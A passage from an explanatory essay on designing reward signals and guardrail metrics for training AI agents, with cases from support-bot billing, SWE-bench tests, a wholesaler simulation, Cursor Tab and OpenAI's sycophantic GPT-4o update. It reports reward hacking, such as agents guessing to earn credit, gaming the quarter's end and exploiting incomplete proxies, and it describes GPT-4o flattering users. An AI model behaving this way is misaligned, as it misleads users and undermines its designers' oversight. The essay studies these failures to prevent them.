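| Zendesk | The agent answers, and a language model that reads the conversation judges the request satisfactorily resolved | 72 hours | A request for more help, or a negative judgment by the model |
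| HubSpot | The agent shares a source or performs an action | 72 hours | The customer asks for a person within that time |
| Ada | An AI classifier finds the conversation relevant, accurate, safe and free of any handoff | 24 hours in web chat, 72 in email | A handoff, or a negative judgment by the classifier |

These rules would rank policies A and B differently. Under Intercom's rule, the result depends on how returning customers get in touch. A leads by 57% to 55% if they all reopen the old conversation, but B leads by 75% to 60% if they all start a new one, because the old resolutions still count. Under HubSpot's rule, B would probably lead, because coming back with another question doesn't cancel a resolution unless the customer asks for a person. After the 72 hours, even negative feedback doesn't change the status.

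The sellers know that a customer's silence is ambiguous. Sher says that Intercom bills for a frustrated customer who receives an answer and leaves, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the customer to a person. In some settings, Intercom also bills when a customer asks for a person, Fin requests more details first, and the customer stops replying. But silence doesn't count as a resolution if Fin's last message was a clarifying question.

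These rules are defensible as billing terms, since a seller can't call every customer who leaves. They would be riskier as a reward for training an agent. The agent would earn full credit when a customer leaves after a guess but nothing when the customer leaves after a clarifying question, so it would learn to guess. It would also have a reason to give customers a form when they ask for a person.

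It is hard to tell from public evidence how often customers stop replying even though their problem hasn't been solved. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, a customer reports checking 16 conversations that the software had marked as resolved and finding that Fin had not solved the problem in 9 of them. That would reduce a resolution rate of 40% to 17.5%, but it is one customer's count from a few weeks of conversations. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), another customer asked Intercom to report how often people write again after an assumed resolution, and Intercom has since marked the request as released. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a support agent trained with reinforcement learning. It calls the share of conversations closed without a human operator "automation" and tracks repeat contact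 separately, because a closed conversation may not be a resolved one.

The choice of time window can also rest on thin evidence. In Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a staff member defends an earlier rule that counted a request as resolved if the customer clicked on a suggested article and was then silent for 72 hours. The staff member's reason is that more than 90% of customers' requests are resolved within 72 hours. That figure measures how fast requests normally close, not how soon customers come back after an article that didn't help.

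Zendesk and Ada now use a language model to separate satisfied customers from those who gave up. This is better than relying on silence alone, since a model can detect when the agent answered the wrong question. But the model has access only to the conversation, so it can't check whether a promised refund arrived. It also makes mistakes. OpenAI, in an account of how Ada uses its models, quotes 80–90% agreement between Ada's system and a human reading the same conversation. At 85% agreement, the two would differ on 150 of 1,000 conversations, while A and B are only 20 apart under the seven-day rule. Such errors may cancel out, but not if the model scores one policy higher for its style.

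Definitions also change while an agent is in use. Until May 2026, Zendesk's reported resolution rate counted only "verified" resolutions, which had passed the model's check. Since then it has also counted "contained" ones, in which the customer asked for nothing more but the conversation failed the check. If 500 of 1,000 conversations are verified and 150 are contained, the reported rate rises from 50% to 65% although the agent has done nothing differently. Zendesk told customers to expect an increase and still bills only for verified resolutions. It has recalculated up to two years of past conversations under the new rule. Ada began introducing a new assessment in November 2026 and has warned that rates may rise or fall. It is not recalculating past conversations, so a chart that spans the change will combine two different measures.

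A definition of success may also widen because the agent has improved. Intercom explains that success "stopped being binary" as Fin took on harder requests, some of which a person had to finish under customers' own policies. Intercom now charges for some handoffs, if the customer configured the procedure to end in one. A handoff can therefore count as a success for Fin but a failure for Ada's agent. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists saved cancellations and upsells as possible outcomes. Talking someone out of cancelling is a success by that definition but arguably a failure by Ada's, since the agent didn't do what the person came for.

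Some buyers avoid having to define a resolution by paying for every conversation, resolved or not. In *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, Jiang (2024) reports that most customers of Decagon, another seller, choose this option, and says this is because nobody wants to argue over whether a customer who left in anger counts as resolved. A designer who trains an agent on resolutions still has to decide whether to count that customer.

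### Code that passes its tests

Programming should be an easier case, because a test either passes or fails. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examined how well test results match the judgment of people who maintain real software. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. The changes were attempts at problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that takes real issues from such projects and uses tests to decide whether a solution works. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change into the project's main code. METR didn't tell them which changes came from an AI.

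Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For instance, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate is 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' test scores were on average about 24 percentage points higher than their maintainer scores. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

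The maintainers objected that some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, that others broke code elsewhere, and that some didn't fix the reported problem even though the tests passed. If the reward is 1 for passing the tests, all of these changes score the same as a clean solution. To train on something closer to the maintainers' standard, a company would have to decide how bad each fault is. Clumsy naming hardly matters in a script that will run once, while a bug in a payment system can cost more than the whole task is worth.

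Each agent had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to feedback, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of better work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, and current models are much stronger, so the size of the gap has probably changed. But the gap arose because the tests didn't cover much of what the maintainers cared about, and that reason still applies.

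METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its 18 tasks came from two large projects and were much bigger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR staff reviewed 15 of the agents' changes and found none that a project could merge without edits. Changes that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, which may be worthwhile for a task of that size. A reward based on repair time would reflect this, whereas a reward for merging without edits would count all of these attempts as failures.

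Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests attached to a change in an open-source project are often too strict for a benchmark, because the author wrote them to check one particular solution and a programmer who solves the problem differently may fail. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed attempts that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found a valid solution for only one. But that sample came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests. A company that builds a training set from its own code would have to do that screening itself.

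Training directly on the merge decision would reward changes whose faults the maintainer missed, although the decision does reflect everything the maintainer noticed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents claimed would make software faster. Of 30 that projects had merged, 18 delivered the improvement on the main workload, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with a change also passed on the old, slow code, so they could not have shown reviewers whether the change worked.

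Other faults appear only after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by agents and compared them with human changes in the same projects over the same length of time. The odds that a change later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of agent changes would. At the time of merging, the changes that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others, so a reward based on what was visible then could hardly separate the two groups. The designer could wait a few weeks for fixes to appear, but this would slow training. The details of the follow-up also matter, as the subtitle of *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), "How Measurement Choices Decide the Verdict", suggests.

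Merge decisions also depend on things other than the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) looked at 8,106 attempted fixes by agents and found that some went unmerged because of timing or a project's workflow. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked programmers how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed all automated checks. When the change was the routine addition of tests, 79.5% were willing if a human had written it and 61.5% if an AI had. This gap may be sensible caution, given how many agents' changes later need fixes. It can't easily explain METR's result, because METR's maintainers didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each change. But a company that rewarded merges would be training its agent partly on reviewers' attitudes to AI.

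### Ninety days of profit

Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had to make many decisions before they could compute profit, even though accountants have already defined it. For *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, they built SMB Bench, a simulation in which a language model does the buying for a fruit and vegetable wholesaler. Each simulated morning for 90 days, the model checks the records, orders stock from suppliers and decides whether to buy expensive emergency supplies when an order would otherwise fall short. The wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with accounts. In some versions, the restaurants and caterers order less for weeks after a short delivery.

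The simulator calculates profit once, at the end:

profit = closing value − opening value = R − G − W − S − O − L

| Term | What it contains |
|---|---|
| R, revenue | Sales to shoppers and accounts, minus refunds |
| G, goods sold | What the wholesaler paid for the stock it sold |
| W, waste | Spoiled and rejected stock, plus closing stock that projected demand cannot use up before it expires |
| S, shortfalls | Compensation of 5% on the value of account orders that fell short |
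| O, operations | Delivery, storage, interest and overhead, plus reserves for pending refunds and claims |
| L, lost demand | A reserve for accounts that have cut their orders after shortfalls: 28 days of lost demand at 30% of the price |

W includes a write-down of closing stock because unsold goods count as an asset. Suppose the buyer ends the quarter with strawberries that cost $8,000, and customers will take only $3,000 worth before the rest spoils. Without the write-down, the $5,000 of waste would fall outside the 90 days and not count against the buyer. The write-down charges it to the buyer in the current quarter, but calculating it requires someone to forecast demand beyond the end of the quarter.

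The reserve for lost demand accounts for damage to customers in a similar way. If a restaurant that used to order 100 kilograms a day at $3 a kilogram now orders 60 because of past shortfalls, the wholesaler loses $120 of sales a day. On a simple reading of the rule, the reserve is $120 × 28 × 0.30, or $1,008. If the buyer saved $2,000 by letting those deliveries fall short, the decision comes out ahead with a 28-day reserve but loses money with a 90-day reserve, which would be $3,240. The simulator's records can't be used to determine how long a real restaurant would keep ordering less, because the designers wrote the simulator's rules.

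Bansal and colleagues foresaw that an agent could game the end of the quarter, and included both adjustments to prevent it. Without them, the metric would still be called profit, but an agent that used up its customers' goodwill in the final week would look like a better buyer.

Before training on whole quarters, the researchers tried a simpler target. They took a single skill, reordering onions after the shelf had run empty, and scored each morning's decision by itself. They reported that training reliably raised this score, but profit over the full 90 days fell and the gains did not carry over to other businesses. Onion orders turned out to affect the rest of the business. Suppliers charge delivery fees that depend on everything on the truck, stock bought today affects spoilage for days, and money spent on onions isn't available for emergency supplies. The score rewarded aggressive onion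 orders without counting their effects on other items. Consultations with wholesalers and an audit of the stock flows helped the researchers explain the failure. Grading complete runs to the last day included the missing costs in the reward.

They then had to decide how to turn profit into a training signal. They restored the simulation to a morning late in another model's past run and had the model in training try four times to finish the quarter from there. The binary reward gave 1 to an attempt that finished without a technical failure and earned more than the original run had, and 0 to any other attempt. The dollar reward compared each attempt's profit with the average of the other three. Dollars contain more information, but over four rounds of training from the same starting points, the share of attempts that reached the end of the quarter fell from 100% to 69% with the dollar reward,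 against 94% with the binary one.

The likely cause is the −$65,000 result assigned to any attempt that crashed, meaning that it ended early, for example because the model wrote a malformed command or ran on too long. Suppose that one of four attempts crashes and the others each lose $20,000, when the original run lost only $4,000. All four did worse than the original run, but training compares each attempt with the average of the other three. For each attempt that finished, that average is −$35,000, so the attempt appears $15,000 better than its peers and training reinforces whatever the model did in it. Long-winded attempts that barely avoided a crash also got this credit. The model's outputs grew longer, and more of them failed. The binary reward gives all four attempts a 0, so the model learns nothing from them. A crash result of −$25,000, which the researchers used for another of their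 businesses, would have cut each finished attempt's apparent advantage in this example to about $1,700.

The binary reward also has drawbacks. It gives the same score for beating the original run by a dollar as for beating it by thousands, and in one group of four attempts, two that missed by about $100 got 0, the same as a crash. The model learned nothing from half of the 16 groups because all four attempts in each had the same result. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, since the two training recipes also scaled the signal differently, but it does show that two rewards built from one definition of profit can train quite different behaviour.

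On a business the model had not seen, the trained version still lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, compared with $5,984 for the untrained version. That difference is small relative to its standard error of $1,133. The untrained version had severe losses, of more than $10,000, in three of twelve quarters, and the trained version had them in one. The trained version also kept its commitments to customers more consistently. This was a simulation with known rules, and a company that trains on its real accounts would be less able to tell which part of its definition of success caused a bad result.

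### The price of a wrong suggestion

Anyone who designs a reward decides, if only by omission, how bad an error is compared with a success. The crash penalty is one example, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published an unusually clear one. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on whether users accept its suggestions, and can release a new version and collect the data for the next training step within two hours.

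Wrong suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability that the user will accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward from showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance that it is accepted, is greater than 0.25. A model that maximises the reward will therefore show suggestions above that threshold and otherwise show nothing. Nobody has to program the threshold, because it follows from the reward for an accepted suggestion and the penalty for a rejected one.

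The same calculation works for any prices. If an acceptance earns a and a rejection costs b, the expected reward is ap − b(1 − p), which is positive when

p > b / (a + b)

When silence earns zero, the threshold for making a suggestion depends only on the ratio of the reward to the penalty. Scores of 3 and −1 give the same 25% threshold as 0.75 and −0.25, and a reward and penalty of equal size give 50%. Scoring silence at zero is also a choice. If silence earned 0.1 and the other scores were 0.75 and −0.25, a suggestion would have to earn more than 0.1 on average, which would raise the threshold to 35%.

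Jackson and colleagues chose the 25% figure themselves rather than deriving it from data. They introduce it with the words "Let's say we want", then choose reward values that produce it. They note that Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, since it also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code. Whatever the reward's form, somebody had to decide how many interruptions a useful suggestion is worth. At 25%, one acceptance makes up for three rejections. GitHub Copilot, a competing tool, once used a separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. If that score estimated the chance of acceptance, as Jackson and colleagues guess, Copilot's designers were willing to tolerate almost six rejections for each acceptance. Either figure could be right for some users, since a beginner may welcome a suggestion that an expert finds irritating.

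Cursor reports that the new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accept about as many suggestions as before, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 30% of them, they accepted 300 and rejected 700. With the new model, they would see 790 suggestions, accept about 303 and reject about 487. This is an improvement if unwanted suggestions are as annoying as Cursor believes.

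These figures don't show that 25% was the best threshold, since Cursor reports no comparison with a model trained for 15% or 40%. They also don't show that programmers worked faster or wrote better code. Users accept a suggestion quickly, before running the program. Someone may press Tab, find a mistake ten minutes later and delete the line, and this reward would still count the suggestion as a success.

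Counting an error that the reward ignores can change the right threshold a great deal. Suppose an accepted suggestion is worth 0.75, but one in ten contains a bug that does 5 units of harm on the same scale. The average acceptance is then worth 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. This equals the penalty for a rejection, so the threshold should be 50%. The simplified reward, which ignores bugs, would keep the threshold at 25%, and the problem would not show up in the acceptance rate.

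The support company has to set similar prices when its agent chooses between answering a question and passing it to staff. Suppose a correct answer saves the company $6 of staff time, a wrong one costs $4 in follow-up work, and a handoff counts as zero. By the formula, the agent should answer whenever it is more than 40% sure. But if a wrong answer about the refund rules also costs the customer $50, and the company includes that loss, an error costs $54 and the agent should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Records of past mistakes can help the company estimate the $50, but its managers have to decide whether to count it.

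## Choosing guardrail metrics and their limits

A company that can't or doesn't want to put a value on a harm can use a guardrail metric to limit it instead. Microsoft uses page load time as a guardrail on Bing and its news site MSN. Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues explain in *A Dirty Dozen* (2017) that almost any new feature makes a page a little slower, so Microsoft's teams expect small slowdowns and generally don't allow large ones. Using this guardrail therefore requires someone to decide how much of a slowdown counts as small.

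### Margins in an A/B test

In an A/B test, the limit is a margin, the δ in the support company's formula. Spotify sells experimentation software and teaches its users how margins work. In an example from its *Lesson 1*, a new feature lowers purchases per visitor by an estimated 0.2%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a loss of 0.7% to a gain of 0.3%. The team decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 1%, so the feature passes because even a 0.7% loss is within the margin. If the margin were 0.5%, the same data would not be enough for the feature to pass.

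A team without a margin can only look for evidence of harm. It would find none here, because the interval includes zero. But it would also find none in a tiny experiment with an interval from −8% to +7.6%, which could miss severe harm.

According to Spotify's *What is a Non-inferiority Margin?*, how much harm to tolerate has "no purely statistical answer". Statistics can show that a margin is too small for the number of users available, in which case harmless changes will usually fail the test. Beyond that, the team has to decide how much it is willing to lose. Even the support company's margin of 0.5 percentage points on cancellations permits 500 extra cancellations if 100,000 customers contact the company in a quarter.

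The team also has to decide how to measure the harm. In one MSN experiment, opening links in a new browser tab raised the homepage's average load time by 8.32%, even though nothing had become slower. In the old version, people returned to the homepage with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from a copy stored in the browser. In the new version, the homepage stayed open in its own tab, so most of those fast reloads disappeared and the average of the remaining loads was higher. A team that automatically rejected any change that failed this guardrail would have rejected a harmless one.

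For this reason, companies usually let people overrule an alarm. At Airbnb, an experiment that fails a guardrail goes to the affected teams for review. InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) reports that the system flags about 25 experiments a month and that reviewers stop about five of them. The figures don't separate false alarms from real losses that the reviewers accepted.

Spotify's advice on overruling a failed guardrail is mixed. Its *Lesson 3* says that a win on the target doesn't excuse the failure, but Rydberg (2026), in *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point*, calls the same situation a judgment call. (The 42% is a loose figure, since the article also applies it to experiments that only failed to improve their target.) Rydberg does insist that teams choose their guardrails before they see the results, because afterwards they will find a way to explain away any loss.

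### Ten small losses

Suppose the support company allows each release of its agent to lower customer retention by up to 0.5%, and ten releases in a row use the whole allowance. Retention is then at

0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951

of its original level, a loss of 4.9%. No alarm goes off, because the company compares each release with the one before it, which already includes the earlier losses. A strict test makes it hard to use the entire margin, since the confidence interval has to lie inside it. But even ten losses of 0.3% would add up to 3%.

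Spotify's *What are Longitudinal Guardrails?* gives the example of fifty experiments that each slow an app by 5 milliseconds, or 250 milliseconds in total. It recommends that companies track the guardrail metric over months and add up the estimated effects of everything they have released, including effects too small to be statistically significant. The support company could also compare retention after every release with its January level. That would cap the total loss, but the teams would share one allowance, and a manager would have to decide who gets to use it.

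Product changes made by people will often stay well within the limit, or even improve the guarded quantity by luck. Training is more likely to use up the allowance because it searches for whatever raises the reward. It can also do so quickly. At Cursor's pace of about one new version every two hours, ten releases take less than a day.

### Penalties and constraints in training

Training can include a guardrail as a penalty or as a constraint. To use a penalty, the designer reduces the reward in proportion to the harm. A constraint instead requires the designer to set the maximum acceptable harm, and training then optimizes the policy within that limit.

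A constraint and a penalty can favour different policies. Suppose that over 1,000 conversations, policy P settles 760 and draws 20 formal complaints, while policy Q settles 780 and draws 26. If the present complaint rate is 2.0% and the margin is 0.2 percentage points, the company will accept at most 22 complaints. The constraint therefore excludes Q, however many conversations it settles. With a penalty, the choice depends on the weight given to each complaint. Q has 20 more settlements and 6 more complaints, so it scores higher if a complaint counts for less than about 3.3 settlements.

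An algorithm can also find the price that enforces a given limit. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this for a language model. Crowdworkers checked answers against 14 predefined categories of harm, and ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harm judgments. In the notation of the support company's formula, with a single guardrail, their method then maximises

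R(π) − λ[g(π) − (b + δ)]

where λ is the price of harm. While the harm g(π) is above the limit, the algorithm raises λ, and once it is below, λ can fall again. This spares the designer from choosing a price. But people still chose the 14 categories, judged the answers and set the limit.

Later methods use different mathematics, but people still make those decisions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds a predefined threshold. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) also takes its minimum requirements as inputs.

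*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports experiments in which a program chose the candidate answer with the highest score for helpfulness minus λ times harm. Average harm exceeded the limit when λ was too low, and the answers lost more helpfulness than the limit required when λ was too high. The best value of λ put average harm right at the limit. So when improving the target metric tends to increase harm, a designer who sets a margin for harm should expect the trained policy to use all of it.

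These limits apply to averages. Dai and colleagues first required every answer to be safe, then replaced this with a limit on average harm, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the stricter version. An average could also hide harm to some of the support company's customers. If the complaint rate for a tenth of them rises from 2% to 4%, the overall rate rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%, which is within the margin. The company could add a separate guardrail for that tenth if it knows which customers they are.

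Guardrails are also harder to overrule in training. Airbnb's reviewers can look at a flagged experiment and decide that the alarm is false. During training, a program applies the penalty to every conversation, and people can intervene only by changing the settings or refusing to release the result.

### What happens to whatever the objective omits

Guardrails are most useful when the target leaves out something that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse this situation mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and wants more of each. A robot changes the world to increase a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited and every attribute uses some, so beyond a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

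Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of these four attributes. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so each extra unit of an attribute uses up more of that limit than the last. Well-being is extremely hard to measure and measuring diversity takes a lot of resources, so the designers put only revenue and quality in the proxy. The table applies these rules to invented starting values, and no attribute in it can fall below zero.

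| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the proxy and total value rise together, but then the proxy keeps rising while total value falls. The last step raises the proxy by about 0.1 and lowers total value by almost 2.

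Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Suppose the robot has finished and well-being is still above its minimum. The robot could then lower well-being slightly and use the freed resources, such as space on the screen, to raise revenue. That would increase the proxy, which doesn't include well-being, so the robot had not finished.

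The table's losses are limited because its attributes can't fall below zero. The paper's main theorem gives the conditions under which any incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off. One condition is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The other is, loosely, that moving the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. In the simple case where attributes contribute separately to value and to resource use, the second condition holds if each attribute has diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit adds less value for the resources it takes.

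These assumptions suit some businesses better than others. In the model, attributes compete once resources are used up, whereas correct answers may improve both a company's revenue and its customers' well-being for a long time. The theorem also concerns a robot that never stops optimising. A company that stopped training at the "early" stage would get the best possible result, but it would need something other than the proxy to recognise that stage, because the proxy would still be rising.

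In this model, a guardrail protects only the attribute it names. If the designers hold well-being at 7, the robot ends with revenue and quality at about 5.05 each, and the total value rises from 16 to 17.1. Diversity still falls to zero because it has no guardrail. If the designers hold both well-being and diversity at 7, the robot has no resources left to move, and the total stays at 16. If they let each fall by 2, the robot reaches the maximum of 20, but they would already have to know the best balance to choose that margin.

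Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two general fixes. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute constant, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They acknowledge that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown. In the second, the person revises the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement, up to a point, if the proxy always includes the attributes that currently matter most, the robot wastes no resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot may waste resources, the safest choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

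Even a complete list of attributes can fail if the weights are wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward for reaching its real goal but then has to wait a very long time before it can reach it again. If the proxy also gives a twentieth of that reward at a useful intermediate step, where the agent can stay indefinitely, the best policy under the proxy is never to leave. Similarly, a support agent given a small reward for each account detail it collects might keep asking for details.

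### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honest or sensible answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened and says that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

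OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each, it trained the model on examples of ideal answers and then used reinforcement learning with reward signals. The signals measured whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked them, and whether they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

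The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

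Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Its offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

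OpenAI therefore had to decide whether good numbers outweighed some testers' unease. It launched because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

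OpenAI then changed its rules so that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception can block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its general release.

### Signals, guardrails and disagreement

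OpenAI's staff decided which signals to combine, which harms to check for, and whether to trust the metrics or the testers when they conflicted.

Combining signals is difficult because changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. In a hypothetical example, the original reward scores an honest answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one. Adding the thumbs signal reduces this lead by 0.15, and another change reduces it by 0.1. The honest answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher and training starts to favour it.

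OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published the weights or a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta varied the weight of a similar signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They trained versions of a chatbot on helpfulness, safety and the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Every version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

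| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions in a live test |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The table shows changes relative to a version with no weight on Love reactions. Both versions scored lower than that baseline on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The chatbot's tone became more positive and bubbly. The researchers also found that a model pushed too hard towards Love reactions repeats closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation.

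Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because they correlated more strongly than thumbs-up ratings with whether users were still active in their second week. They also say that the choice of a signal often begins with "vibes". They preferred the smaller weight as a healthy balance, which is a judgment about how much helpfulness to trade for Love reactions. Meta gives user signals a lesser role in training its social chat characters. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) use the preferences of trained annotators as the primary reward, because user signals are noisy even after heavy filtering.

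OpenAI knew that GPT-4o might be sycophantic, but it had no test for sycophancy that a model had to pass before release. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and researchers at the company were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The case is therefore weak evidence that designers can't understand what a capable system will do. It better supports the claim that companies don't always measure the harms they know about.

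A sycophancy test also requires a definition of sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of openly available models from five families and found two sycophantic behaviours with different origins. One was abandoning a stated answer when the user objects. It was largely absent before the models received their later training as assistants and present in every version afterwards. A company that measured only how often its model gives in to objections could miss that the model praises a terrible business plan, because the user in that conversation hasn't objected.

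OpenAI had some reason to trust the A/B test over its testers, since Microsoft's experiments had shown that experts' forecasts about products are often wrong. But OpenAI's testers were reporting what the model was like to use, not forecasting. The model's good results in the A/B test were also a poor check on the new reward signal, because the model had been trained to earn more approval and thumbs ratings were among the things the test measured.

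The new rule allows testers' impressions to stop a launch, but doesn't specify how strong they must be. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had been uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If half of all updates raise such false alarms, a strict version of the rule would block many good releases. If false alarms are rare, OpenAI should have given great weight to the testers' unease before the April launch.

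### Whether longer lists solve the problem

Companies can reply that their guardrails accumulate. They add a check after each failure, later releases have to pass it, and new teams inherit the whole list. Spotify, for example, requires every experiment to monitor company-wide guardrails such as app stability, plus others for the part of the product under test. This works well against harms that recur. Almost any change to an app can make it crash more or load more slowly, so a check written years ago is still useful.

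People can also add guardrails before anything goes wrong. Spotify's *Beyond Winning* describes a metric for the share of experiments that yield a usable conclusion. Its designers foresaw that teams could raise this share by looking only for large effects, so they proposed guardrails on precision, the number of experiments, and the share of experiments that find an improvement.

Each added guardrail makes a harmless change less likely to pass them all, unless the test includes more users. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes Spotify's rule for releasing a change. At least one target metric must improve, every guardrail must stay within its margin, no metric may get significantly worse, and the experiment must pass quality checks. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each guardrail, and the results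 are independent, its chance of passing ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. To bring the overall chance back to 80% under the paper's basic correction, the change needs about a 98% chance of passing each guardrail, which by the standard sample-size formula takes more than twice as many users. A company without that many users must either widen its margins, and so tolerate more harm, or reject most of its harmless changes.

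A long list of guardrails can also leave out an important harm, because it contains only harms that someone has recognised and considered worth measuring. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimising a proxy that includes 99 of 100 attributes still drives the last one to its minimum if the process converges. Real systems may stop well short of that, but the result shows why the number of guardrails is a poor measure of safety.

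New uses can make an old list of harms inadequate. OpenAI says that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been one of its primary focuses. Flattery is annoying in a chat about recipes but dangerous when someone is deciding whether to stop taking medication. A list from early 2024 could have been sensible at the time but given sycophancy too little weight for these later uses.

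Learning from experience is also slow when the harm is hard to see. OpenAI recognised its mistake within days because the model's behaviour was obvious to anyone who talked to it. But the bias in the hospital software became known only when an independent team compared the scores with patients' actual illnesses. Similarly, some of the support company's customers never learn that they were misinformed. To discover that it needs a guardrail for them, the company would have to get someone who knows the refund rules to read a sample of conversations, including ones that its metrics count as successes.

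## Checking a metric against human judgment before training on it

Before the support company trains an agent to increase the number of settled conversations, it wants evidence that this number is worth increasing. It can get some by comparing the number with a standard it trusts more, such as experts' verdicts on past changes, a slower metric like retention, or the opinions of people who read the conversations. This comparison can expose a bad metric, but someone has to supply the standard.

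### Experts' verdicts on past experiments

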